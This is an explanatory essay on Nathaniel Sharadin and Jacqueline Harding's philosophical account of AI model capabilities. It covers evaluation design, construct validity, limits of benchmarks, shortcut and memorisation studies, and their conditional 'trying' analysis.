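# Nathaniel Sharadin on what AI evaluations measure

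## Capability claims, benchmarks and construct validity

AI developers, regulators and researchers often say that an AI model can do something, such as pass a bar exam, write a convincing phishing email or design a toxic molecule. The evidence usually comes from an evaluation, in which someone gives the model tasks and scores its outputs. The score describes the model's performance on those tasks under those conditions, but people use it to claim a broader ability that should extend to other tasks and settings. How far the score supports that claim depends on what it means to say that software "can" do something.

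Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher who works on epistemology, value theory and AI, has taken up this question. Sharadin is an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong, according to the AI & Humanity Lab's *People* page, and the university's own *People* page also lists a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The theory appears in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a paper begun during that fellowship and written with Jacqueline Harding of Stanford University. Harding and Sharadin (2024) state that they formed the ideas together and that Harding wrote most of the text. In mid-2026 PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, still listed the paper as forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

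Sharadin's other work touches on evaluation only in passing. In a short co-authored 2023 article on language models and biological risk, he endorses expert testing of biomedical AI systems before release. In *Morality first?* (2024), he argues against teaching AI systems moral values before other values. He remarks that ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to detecting the distortion this causes, but offers no theory of testing.

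### The parts of an evaluation

Linguists and philosophers call phrases such as "can" and "is able to" ability modals. Harding and Sharadin consider only sentences of the form "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ (phi) is an activity. Examples are "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" and "CICERO is able to deceive humans", where CICERO is a system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Claims about what users can do with a model are different. Inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot create it by itself. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about users to another paper. They also take no stand on whether models are agents. People say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture without implying that the atmosphere has a mind.

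The capability claims at issue are generic, meaning they don't tie an ability to a particular moment. "Jian can hit a home run" is generic, and it can be true even if a wild pitch makes the specific claim "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" false.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate what it takes to test a generic claim with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The tester first has to decide what will count as telling them apart. The tester could show Kevin some genuine vases and some forgeries and ask for a verdict on each, or could ask him to list the features that distinguish the two without showing him any vases. Harding and Sharadin call such a choice an "operationalisation construct", or operationalisation for short. It determines the queries, which are the particular occasions on which Kevin can show the ability, and a success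 condition for each query. In the first version of the test, each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the tester already knows about the vase.

The same parts appear in tests of language models. If the ability is adding positive two-digit integers, a query is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. Machine-learning researchers call a correct answer written down in advance a gold label. If the ability is judging whether film reviews are favourable, each review is a query. Success conditions usually apply to outputs, but they could also apply to what happens inside the model. For example, a tester might require the model to represent a certain property of the input or perform a certain kind of computation on it. Scoring such a test would require methods from interpretability research, the study of models' inner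 workings.

Kevin's verdicts also depend on background conditions, such as the light in the room, how long he has with each vase and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. For a language model, an important background condition is the prompting strategy, the procedure that turns a query into an input. A language model cannot process the pair (23, 34) as it stands. One strategy maps every pair (x, y) to the question "What is x + y?", and another might put several solved sums before the question. Formally, a prompting strategy can be any function from queries to inputs, so a single query corresponds to many possible inputs, and the model's behaviour can differ a good deal between them.

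### Where the model ends

When a person takes the vase test, it is clear who is being tested, but it is less clear what is being tested when a language model is evaluated, because what people use under a model's name is a system made of several parts.

At its core is a function that Harding and Sharadin write as p_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. It does not handle text directly. A tokenizer must first cut the user's text into tokens, and an inference procedure must afterwards turn the scores into probabilities and choose the next token. The usual conversion is the softmax function with a setting called the temperature, T. If z_i is the score of token i, then

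P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, scoring 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. The rule for choosing matters as well. A greedy rule always takes the likeliest token, while other rules draw at random from the likelier ones. The same core function can thus give a different answer when someone changes a setting outside it.

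Companies add further layers to commercial products. They may screen inputs and outputs with content filters, insert instructions before the user's first message, supply documentation for tools the model can call, or connect the model to a system that runs the code it writes. Users often cannot see these additions, and Harding and Sharadin regard the secrecy around them as a serious obstacle to evaluation.

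Harding and Sharadin identify the model with p_θ alone, that is, its parameters and architecture. They exclude the hardware because people who make claims about GPT-4 rarely have particular chips in mind. They count the tokenizer, the inference procedure, the filters and the hidden instructions as background conditions, mainly because evaluators vary these things and still take themselves to be testing the same model. Even the tokenizer, which stays the same throughout training, can be changed. They cite an experiment in which language models did significantly better on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles once the researchers changed how the puzzles were split into tokens.

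Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention, to be judged by how useful it is for evaluation. Their rule for drawing it, the fixed point perspective, is that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of the model. On this view, software that chains many calls to a language model in complex ways may amount to a change in architecture and so create a new model with its own abilities.

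Under this rule, evaluators with unequal access may disagree about what counts as part of the model. An outside researcher who reaches a commercial model only through the company's website never varies the filters or the hidden instructions, and so has some reason to count them as part of the model. The company's staff can switch them off and would count them as background. The researcher might then report that the model cannot write malware and the staff that it can, even though they agree on all the facts. Harding and Sharadin's wording covers "all evaluations", which favours leaving the filters out of the model if anyone varies them, but an outsider may be unable to find out whether anyone does. A capability claim is easier to check if it states which parts of the system were in place during the test.

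### Construct validity

A carefully run evaluation can still test the wrong thing. If Kevin sorts only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence of his skill with Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Psychologists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A construct is a trait, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can observe directly. The idea goes back to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

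Harding and Sharadin list several things that count in favour of an operationalisation. It has face validity if it intuitively seems to match the ability. Asking Kevin about vases has face validity, but asking him to recite the names of Ming emperors does not. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability, as when people who sort vases well can also list the signs of a forgery. Divergent validity requires the test to be sufficiently distinct from tests of other abilities. If scores on the vase test merely tracked scores on an eyesight test, there would be little reason to think high scorers knew about porcelain.

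They give most attention to ecological validity, which they think machine-learning researchers neglect. An operationalisation has it if the test resembles the circumstances in which the model will be used. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, for example, an ecologically valid test would contain a higher proportion of such reviews than a general test of film-review classification. So an operationalisation can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For someone interested in reviews of every kind, the romantic-comedy test is evidence only of a narrower ability.

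Of these criteria, face validity is probably the least dependable for AI models. People's sense of what a task demands comes from experience with human test-takers, and a model may reach the same answers in a very different way. A bar exam looks like a test of legal skill partly because few people could pass it from memory, but the questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. Convergent and divergent validity are harder to satisfy by appearance alone because they require results from several tests. But the tester must know beforehand which tests should give similar results, which is far from obvious for an ability as broad as reasoning.

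### What a benchmark fixes

Most published evaluations use benchmarks, standard tests that many researchers run on many models. Harding and Sharadin describe a benchmark as one operationalisation fixed in the form of a dataset and a performance metric. The dataset is a set of queries or, in some recent benchmarks, a fixed procedure for generating them. The metric combines the results on those queries, often into a single number such as the percentage correct. Using a benchmark saves evaluators the work of writing queries and lets separate research groups compare results under the same definition of success. Harding and Sharadin think benchmarks have played a large part, perhaps the largest, in the empirical progress of machine learning.

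A frozen test, however, cannot adapt to the setting in which a model is used. What people mean by "classifying film reviews" or "writing code" varies with the setting, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that every benchmark has an operationalisation gap, a difference between the ability it is supposed to measure and the ability that matters in deployment. The gap can arise because the mix of queries differs between the test and actual use, or because the metric is too coarse to show differences that matter. A single accuracy figure can hide that a system does much worse on some groups of people than on others, as researchers found with commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Success conditions can also be brittle. In 2023 GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update, but its score dropped because the scoring method could not handle a superficial change in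 how the model formatted its code.

Harding and Sharadin use these limits to argue that a benchmark cannot be part of the definition of a capability. Most activities people care about have no benchmark, because benchmarks take a lot of work to build. People still make reasonable judgements about these abilities, often by inferring them from performance on other tasks. For example, researchers commonly treat scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a sign of how a model will do on many narrower tasks that have no benchmark. If a capability claim meant that a model would score well on the relevant benchmark, claims about abilities without one would have no clear meaning.

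Nor can researchers always close the gap by building more benchmarks. Some abilities are, in Harding and Sharadin's phrase, "benchmark-resistant", unsuited to any test whose success conditions are settled in advance and do not depend on the person running it. They give four sorts of example:

- abilities that most humans lack and that researchers understand poorly, such as making new scientific or mathematical discoveries
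- abilities with a subjective component, such as writing beautiful poetry
- abilities that it would be dangerous or unethical to train a model to have, such as synthesising new pathogens or persuading people with depression to harm themselves
- very specific abilities, such as organising one particular user's calendar

The entry for mathematical discovery seems only partly right. A tester can use open problems as queries and proof-checking software to decide whether a submitted proof is correct, which gives a success condition that needs no human judge. Such a test would not measure whether a result was worth finding or helped anyone understand the subject. Resistance to benchmarks therefore seems to be a matter of degree that depends on how much of an ability the tester is willing to leave out.

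A defender of benchmarks could broaden the term to include tests in which human experts judge each answer as it comes in. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this option but say that their target is the narrower notion of a test that works the same way whoever runs it. The defender might also say that a model has an ability if it would do well on an ideal benchmark, even one that nobody has built. This reply fails because an ideal benchmark's queries and success conditions would have to match the ability, and a person would already need to know what the ability is to identify such a benchmark.

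### Other work on the validity of AI benchmarks

Harding and Sharadin make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how many existing benchmarks are badly designed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on that point in *Measuring what Matters*, for which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. They found recurring problems in the choice of what to measure, in the tasks and in the scoring, which correspond closely to Harding and Sharadin's ability, queries and success conditions. They concluded that these problems weaken the claims that researchers base on the results, and they made eight recommendations for people who design benchmarks. Because their sample comes from leading conferences, it provides no direct evidence about companies' private tests of their own models. A flaw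 in a benchmark's design also weakens the evidence that a particular model has the ability in question, but does not prove that the model lacks it.

Two other proposals from 2025 borrow more directly from the social sciences. Hanna Wallach and colleagues, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate a broad "background concept", such as everything people might mean by hate speech, from a "systematized concept", an explicit definition that a group of researchers has chosen. The researchers then build a measuring instrument based on that definition and apply it to get individual measurements. Harding and Sharadin go from the ability to its operationalisation in one step. The extra stage in Wallach's framework lets people argue about the definition before anyone writes test questions. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Measurement to Meaning*,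 start from the claim someone wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. High marks on a mathematics benchmark may support the claim that a model can answer questions of that type, but the claim that it can reason in general needs much more evidence. This agrees with Harding and Sharadin's view that an operationalisation can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology of where a word like "reasoning" should get its meaning. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning is a real attribute and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, because interpretability research has so far mostly identified mechanisms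 for narrow behaviour such as addition, and the evidence for mechanisms behind complex abilities is still fragmentary. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this account does little to explain what the score measures.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's own answer, which is that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network. This is a web of theoretical and statistical relations to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities is an example. Its lowest level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The next level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, each modeled as a weighted combination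 of tasks. The top level is a general factor that explains why the broad abilities tend to correlate. Freiesleben wants researchers to settle on such a network before they write a benchmark. Otherwise they risk leaving out parts of the ability, as they would if they tested reasoning with syllogisms alone.

Convergent and divergent validity depend on expectations about which tests should agree and which should not. A nomological network supplies those expectations, filling a gap in Harding and Sharadin's treatment. Such a network matters most for broad abilities. Adding two-digit numbers, which Harding and Sharadin count as a capability and Freiesleben would class as a task, has a clear enough meaning without any surrounding theory.

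The best-developed networks describe human beings, and Freiesleben admits that a theory of human cognition may not carry over to language models. He would start from one anyway, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect roughly what they would of a person who reasons well. If language models' abilities turned out to correlate differently, researchers could revise the network. They would then have to either keep the word "reasoning" for a pattern of abilities unlike the human one or conclude that the benchmark had been measuring something else.

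## Why reliable success does not prove an ability

Even with a well-chosen operationalisation, a tester still has to decide how often a model must succeed, and under what conditions, to count as having an ability. Harding and Sharadin approach this problem through a deliberately crude test, the naive evaluation protocol. The tester chooses an operationalisation, writes one query, fixes one set of background conditions and runs the query through the model. The tester then concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

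### Reliability

Under the naive protocol, Kevin would see one vase and have an even chance of passing by guessing. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about models with an imaginary one called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability, from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the chance that UNIFORM produces a particular answer of n tokens is 1/Vⁿ. With 50,000 tokens, it would give a particular two-token answer about once in 2.5 billion attempts. The chance is never zero, so UNIFORM could match any answer from an ordinary language model. Harding and Sharadin still think it has very few abilities.

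They therefore require that, other things being equal, more reliable success count as stronger evidence of an ability. This is why a few impressive outputs picked out by a developer prove little. They set no general threshold for reliability, because they think it depends on the ability. They say that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. But if one possible success were enough to have an ability, UNIFORM would have the ability to produce hate speech. The concern in such cases seems to be about the output, which can do harm whether or not the model has an ability to produce it.

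Scores for current models depend heavily on how much consistency the tester demands. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to about 86%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The figures also don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from tasks that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

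Kelly and colleagues call success on any of several tries the "capability ceiling" and consistent success the "reliability floor". Extra tries also make a model that is guessing more likely to succeed at least once. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin gets at least one right answer in four tries about 94% of the time.

### Competence and performance

Running many queries accounts for luck, but a tester who runs them all under the same conditions can still mistake a failure for a lack of ability. Kevin may be an excellent judge of porcelain but do badly because he is distracted or the light is poor. Harding and Sharadin draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which a person has regardless of the circumstances, and performance, which varies with them.

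Language models often do better when the prompt contains solved examples or asks them to write out their reasoning step by step, and sampling tokens differently can also raise their scores. Some prompts get models to answer queries they would normally refuse. Since none of these changes alters the model's parameters, Harding and Sharadin conclude that its abilities stay the same and that only the method of eliciting them has changed.

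That conclusion is safer for some changes than for others. Better light reveals a skill Kevin already has, but a handbook on Ming porcelain would supply part of it. A prompt full of solved examples could reveal a skill the model already has or supply part of it.

### The orthodox analysis

Requiring reliable success, while allowing for failures in unsuitable conditions, leads to a natural definition. A model is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably φs across the queries. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, after a name that Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues gave to a view that goes back to the work of David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer in the 1970s. It excludes UNIFORM and makes room for Kevin's bad days. Harding and Sharadin think it is still too generous, and their argument runs as follows:

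1. If the orthodox analysis is right, reliable success in some set of conditions is enough for an ability.
2. A person or a model can succeed reliably by doing something else that happens to give the same answers.
3. Someone who succeeds only in that way lacks the ability.
4. So reliable success is not enough, and the orthodox analysis is wrong.

Suppose Kevin labels almost every vase correctly. He may remember the labels from seeing these vases before. His score would then show that he can recognise vases he has seen, but it would be no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, which works if the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He might even be guessing, though this becomes hard to believe as the successes mount up, since the chance of guessing right on 20 vases in a row is about one in a million.

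Harding and Sharadin give a similar example for a language model. A user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but only because it followed the instruction. They conclude that a theory of capabilities must meet a further requirement, non-coincidence. The theory should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of an ability and provide a way to identify them.

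### Shortcuts in inference tests

Harding and Sharadin cite two studies to show that the problem affects real models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right without understanding either sentence, by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made up of words from the premise. The same assumption gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge."

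They also looked for two narrower rules. One treats any unbroken string of words in the premise as implied, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. The other treats any complete grammatical unit in the premise as implied, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

To find out whether models used these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 pairs. One of them, BERT, was a leading language model of the time and scored about 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although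 guessing would have given 50%. BERT did better than the others on some of these pairs, but it scored 0% on those that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers who took part of the test scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so their errors probably had a different cause.

The experiment supports the claim that when BERT was right about pairs with complete overlap, it was often right by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin go further than the evidence when they take it to show that the three shortcuts largely explain BERT's high scores on standard inference tests. Only 2,419 of the MNLI training pairs, about 0.6%, have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and the rules as McCoy and colleagues define them don't apply to the rest. A looser tendency to answer "implied" when many of the words match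 might explain more of the 84%, but HANS was not designed to measure that.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built on the same patterns as HANS, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. Retraining changes a model's parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's way of identifying models, the researchers were now testing different ones. The improved results therefore do not show that the original models had a hidden ability.

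### Memorised answers

The other study, by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues in 2023, tested causal reasoning with the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables. The task is to decide which variable in each pair influences the other. For example, altitude affects temperature. Statistical methods try to work out the direction from measurements, whereas the language models could answer from the names of the variables. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), a survey of the field, GPT-4 was right 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the better of two statistical methods.

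Kıcıman and colleagues then checked whether the models had memorised the dataset. They gave the models the first few columns, including each row's number and the variable names, and asked them to fill in the rest. GPT-4 reproduced 61% of the missing cells and 25% of the rows without error, so the dataset was probably in its training data. Harding and Sharadin say GPT-4 had "largely memorised" it.

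However, recall on this scale probably does not fully explain GPT-4's score of 96%, because GPT-3.5 recalled almost as much of the dataset (58% of cells and 19% of rows) but was right about only 81% of the pairs. The survey concludes that memorisation has only a marginal influence on reasoning performance, partly because GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about five points in another experiment that replaced causal stories that fit common sense with nonsensical ones. That conclusion seems too strong for the Tübingen pairs, because a model may remember which variable is the cause without being able to reproduce the whole row.

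How much memorisation matters also depends on the ability in question. People who know that altitude affects temperature usually answer from memory too, which is a good way to know familiar causal facts but not a way to infer causes from data. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on the pairs does not imply an ability for causal inference, especially when the model never sees the measurements.

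*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar memorisation tests on widely used benchmarks for causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables affect others. The results cast doubt on whether these benchmarks measure causal reasoning, and the paper calls for new ones that have not leaked into training data.

### Objections to the argument

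According to Harding and Sharadin, a model may lack an ability even though it "can" do the task in a circumstantial sense. That sense concerns only what is possible in the circumstances. UNIFORM can pass the bar exam in this sense, because nothing rules out the right sequence of tokens. Evaluators usually want a sense of "can" that separates UNIFORM from a model that knows some law. This distinction works well for claims meant to predict success on new tasks. But someone who only wants to know whether a system might ever output a certain dangerous text needs the circumstantial sense, and for that purpose an accidental success matters as much as any other. Harding and Sharadin accept that this sense may be relevant to decisions about where to use a model.

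If a shortcut such as a simple rule gave Kevin the right verdict on every possible vase, it would be strange to insist that he couldn't detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin agree, and say he would have the ability by means of the rule. They say the same if he has memorised every Ming vase, presumably because he could then reject any vase he didn't recognise. For them, a success is coincidental only if the shortcut and the ability would give different answers in some possible case.

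This concession gives a defender of the orthodox analysis a reply. If a possible case separates the shortcut from the ability, a tester can use that case as a query. Kevin would fail on a well-preserved forgery, and BERT failed on HANS. Neither succeeds reliably across the full range of queries, so the orthodox analysis already implies that neither has the ability. On this view, the examples show only that the original tests were too narrow, which is a problem of construct validity.

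The instruction to output 57 is harder to deal with in this way. Harding and Sharadin's example covers a single sum, but it is easy to extend because they let a prompting strategy be any function from queries to inputs. Suppose the strategy works out x + y for each pair (x, y) and tells the model to output the result. Any model that can copy a number will then get every sum right, and the orthodox analysis implies that it can add. A defender of the analysis could exclude prompts that contain the answer, but prompts can help in subtler ways. The defender would need a general rule for distinguishing prompts that reveal an ability from prompts that substitute for it, and the orthodox analysis does not contain one.

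### What practitioners mean by "capability"

Harding and Sharadin suggest that the orthodox analysis is the one machine-learning practitioners work with. They do not survey practitioners, and they also say that practitioners widely accept that some successes are not evidence of an ability, which is in some tension with the suggestion. Usage in 2026 is mixed. The "capability ceiling" of Kelly and colleagues requires less than the orthodox analysis, since one success in several tries is enough.

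Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, give an explicit definition. They study whether researchers can transfer an ability from one language model to another without training. They count a capability as present in a model M if its average score,

E[m(M; q, p)],

is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of meaning in the queries and prompts. Here m is the score for query q with prompt p, and the average runs over a range of queries and prompts.

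Averaging over prompts is different from looking for one set of conditions in which the model succeeds. Suppose a model scores 95% with one prompt and 5% with each of nine others, all equally common. Its average is 14%. If the baseline is 20%, the model lacks the capability under this definition, but the orthodox analysis implies that the model has it if 95% counts as reliable.

Balasubramanian and colleagues come closer to the orthodox analysis when they distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. The model in the example would have a latent capability. Steering alters a model's internal activations while it runs, which is a much bigger intervention than changing the prompt. In one experiment, they took a direction in activation space from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter version.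 The smaller model's accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. Whether it could already solve the extra problems depends on whether the added direction counts as a background condition or as a change to the model.

Their demand that performance survive small changes rules out some coincidences, such as success that depends on memorising a question's exact wording, but not a shortcut that works across the whole chosen range of queries. Kevin could still pass by sorting the vases by wear if every forgery in the range happened to be worn.

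## Ability as success when the model tries

Almost any model can pass an addition test if the prompt supplies the answers. To exclude such successes without listing forbidden prompts, Harding and Sharadin consider what the model is doing when it succeeds. On their view, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries. They adapt this idea from an old theory of human ability, replacing its appeal to a person's will with a claim about what best explains the model's output.

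### The conditional analysis of human ability

In its simplest form, the conditional analysis holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that liberty is the power to act or not act as the will determines. In the twentieth century, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer used it to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. As Whittle explains in *Dispositional Compatibilism* (2010), they reasoned that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to, which can be true even if something determined her actual choice.

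J. L. Austin challenged the analysis in 1956 with the case of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer tried and failed, so it is false that he would have succeeded if he tried, yet he was surely able to make the putt. Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that the analysis can also count people as able to do things they cannot do. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets may be unable to take one, even though he would take one if he tried. People can also do some things only without trying. A healthy person can breathe normally for five minutes, but trying to do so tends to make the breathing less normal.

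Later defenders Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara revised the theory to deal with these cases by treating abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, so something can have a disposition even when the matching "if" sentence is false. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach still has some of the old analysis's problems.

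In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) kept the "if" but allowed the person to try something other than A. On their account, someone is able to do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried to do that action. A person can breathe normally because she would do so if she tried to work on a paper. The man with the aversion can't take a sweet if taking one isn't practically available to him. Availability usually depends on what the person knows. If one of 100 buttons wins a prize and Lizzie doesn't know which, she can press any button, but it isn't clearly true that she is able to win.

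### The definition for models

Harding and Sharadin accept that the simple analysis fails as a general theory of "can". They borrow its conditional form for a narrower purpose and call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA. Once a tester has fixed an operationalisation, the definition runs as follows:

*M is able to φ if and only if, in at least one set of background conditions, this holds reliably across the queries: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds at φ-ing.*

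The first part is the same as in the orthodox analysis, so it too allows for failures in poor conditions and excludes lucky answers. The word "reliably" also allows for an occasional miss, so the golfer example is no longer a problem.

The new part is the "if" clause, which means that an output directed at something other than φ-ing counts neither for nor against the ability. Other recent definitions in machine learning have no such clause. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of a correct answer passes a threshold, δ, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. Both definitions deal with luck and isolated failures, but a model that has memorised the answers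 can also have a high success probability and a stable pattern of performance.

### Trying as a kind of explanation

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" clause and say their account doesn't depend on whether the word is apt. Philosophers of action often analyse trying in terms of the will, but Harding and Sharadin mean only that the output has a teleological explanation, one that explains behaviour by the end it is directed at. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations reduce to causes, such as a person's beliefs and desires. Harding and Sharadin think a tester can judge these explanations without settling that dispute, because a good explanation lets the tester predict what would have happened if things had been different.

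Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. It may have added the numbers, or it may have repeated a number from its instructions. The tester can find out which by asking for 24 + 34. If the model was adding, it will answer 58, and if it was repeating the number, it will still answer 57. This test doesn't require the model to want anything or to be conscious.

Trying in this sense doesn't guarantee success. A model that usually fails to carry the one may still be trying to add, and its wrong answers then count against its ability to add. When a model isn't trying to add, some other activity, such as multiplying or producing numbers at random, better explains its output.

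### The behavioural test

To make the definition usable, Harding and Sharadin offer a test with two conditions. A model's output is directed at φ-ing if and only if:

1. the output changes when the tester changes the input in ways relevant to φ-ing
2. the output stays the same when the tester changes the input in irrelevant ways

A relevant change alters the query, here the pair of numbers, while an irrelevant change alters the wording around it. The tester should use only changes that could arise where the model will be used. If every user will write in English, the tester has no reason to translate the question into French.

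The table applies the test to three prompts. The answers are what one would expect if the model adds correctly or follows its instructions, not experimental results.

| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 57 | No, fails condition 1 |
| An instruction to answer every question with a random number from 50 to 60, then "What is 23 + 34?" | probably a new number | probably a new number | No, fails condition 2 |

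For the second prompt, the tester can also check the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number it was given. If it is, changing the 57 in the instruction should change the model's response, but replacing the word "output" with "say" should not.

The third prompt shows why one change is not enough. If the model picks at random, with equal probability, from the eleven numbers from 50 to 60, it has a one in eleven chance of repeating 57 after the rewording and appearing to pass condition 2. With three rewordings, the chance that it repeats 57 every time falls to about one in 1,300. But a real model may not pick each number with equal probability. If the inference procedure always takes the most likely token, the model might answer 57 under every wording, and then only changing the numbers would reveal that it had not really passed.

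The test also has to change the right part of the prompt. In the earlier example, a prompting strategy puts the correct sum into an instruction. If the tester replaces (23, 34) with (24, 34) and runs the strategy again, the instruction changes too, so the model correctly answers 58 whether it is adding or copying. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change the numbers in the question and leave the instruction alone. But such a mismatched prompt might never occur in actual use, and Harding and Sharadin's restriction to realistic changes would then rule it out.

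### Different sums with the same answer

Condition 1 has a flaw if read literally. Replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35 changes the query, so it counts as a relevant change, but a perfect adder still answers 57 and so fails the condition. There are 37 other ordered pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 57. The flaw is worse in tasks with only two possible answers. For example, a good classifier of film reviews should give the same verdict when one favourable review replaces another.

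The obvious fix is to limit condition 1 to changes that alter the correct answer. This gives the right result for the perfect adder and leaves the verdicts in the table unchanged. But the tester must then know how the correct answer would change, which is easy for sums and hard for abilities such as scientific discovery.

Even with this repair, some other activities pass as adding. A model that multiplies whenever it sees a plus sign gives 782 for 23 and 34 and 816 for 24 and 34, however the question is worded. It meets both conditions, although Harding and Sharadin name multiplication as one of the activities that trying to add should exclude. Changing the pair from (23, 34) to (22, 35) would distinguish the two, because the sum stays at 57 while the product falls from 782 to 770. Harding and Sharadin do say that testers must look for changes where the rival explanations predict different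 outputs, and this advice separates adding from multiplying better than the two conditions do.

### The evaluation protocol

The definition leads to a procedure for testing a model:

1. Choose an operationalisation and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every query under each set of conditions.
4. Check whether each output is an attempt, using a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that are not.
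5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts. Otherwise conclude that it lacks the ability.

Fixing the test in advance matters because a tester who could decide afterwards what counts as an attempt could discard the embarrassing failures.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 queries. The model refuses 40 and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly. Its raw score is 57%, but its success rate when it tries is 57/60, or 95%. The raw score is a better guide to how often a user will get a correct answer with this prompt, while the success rate when it tries is better evidence of what the model can do.

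With a second prompt, the model makes only three attempts, all correct. Its success rate when trying is 100%, but a model that was right half the time would also get all three right one time in eight. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the tester discards more outputs. They suggest that evaluators who find only a narrow range of attempts may need success conditions about the model's internal states.

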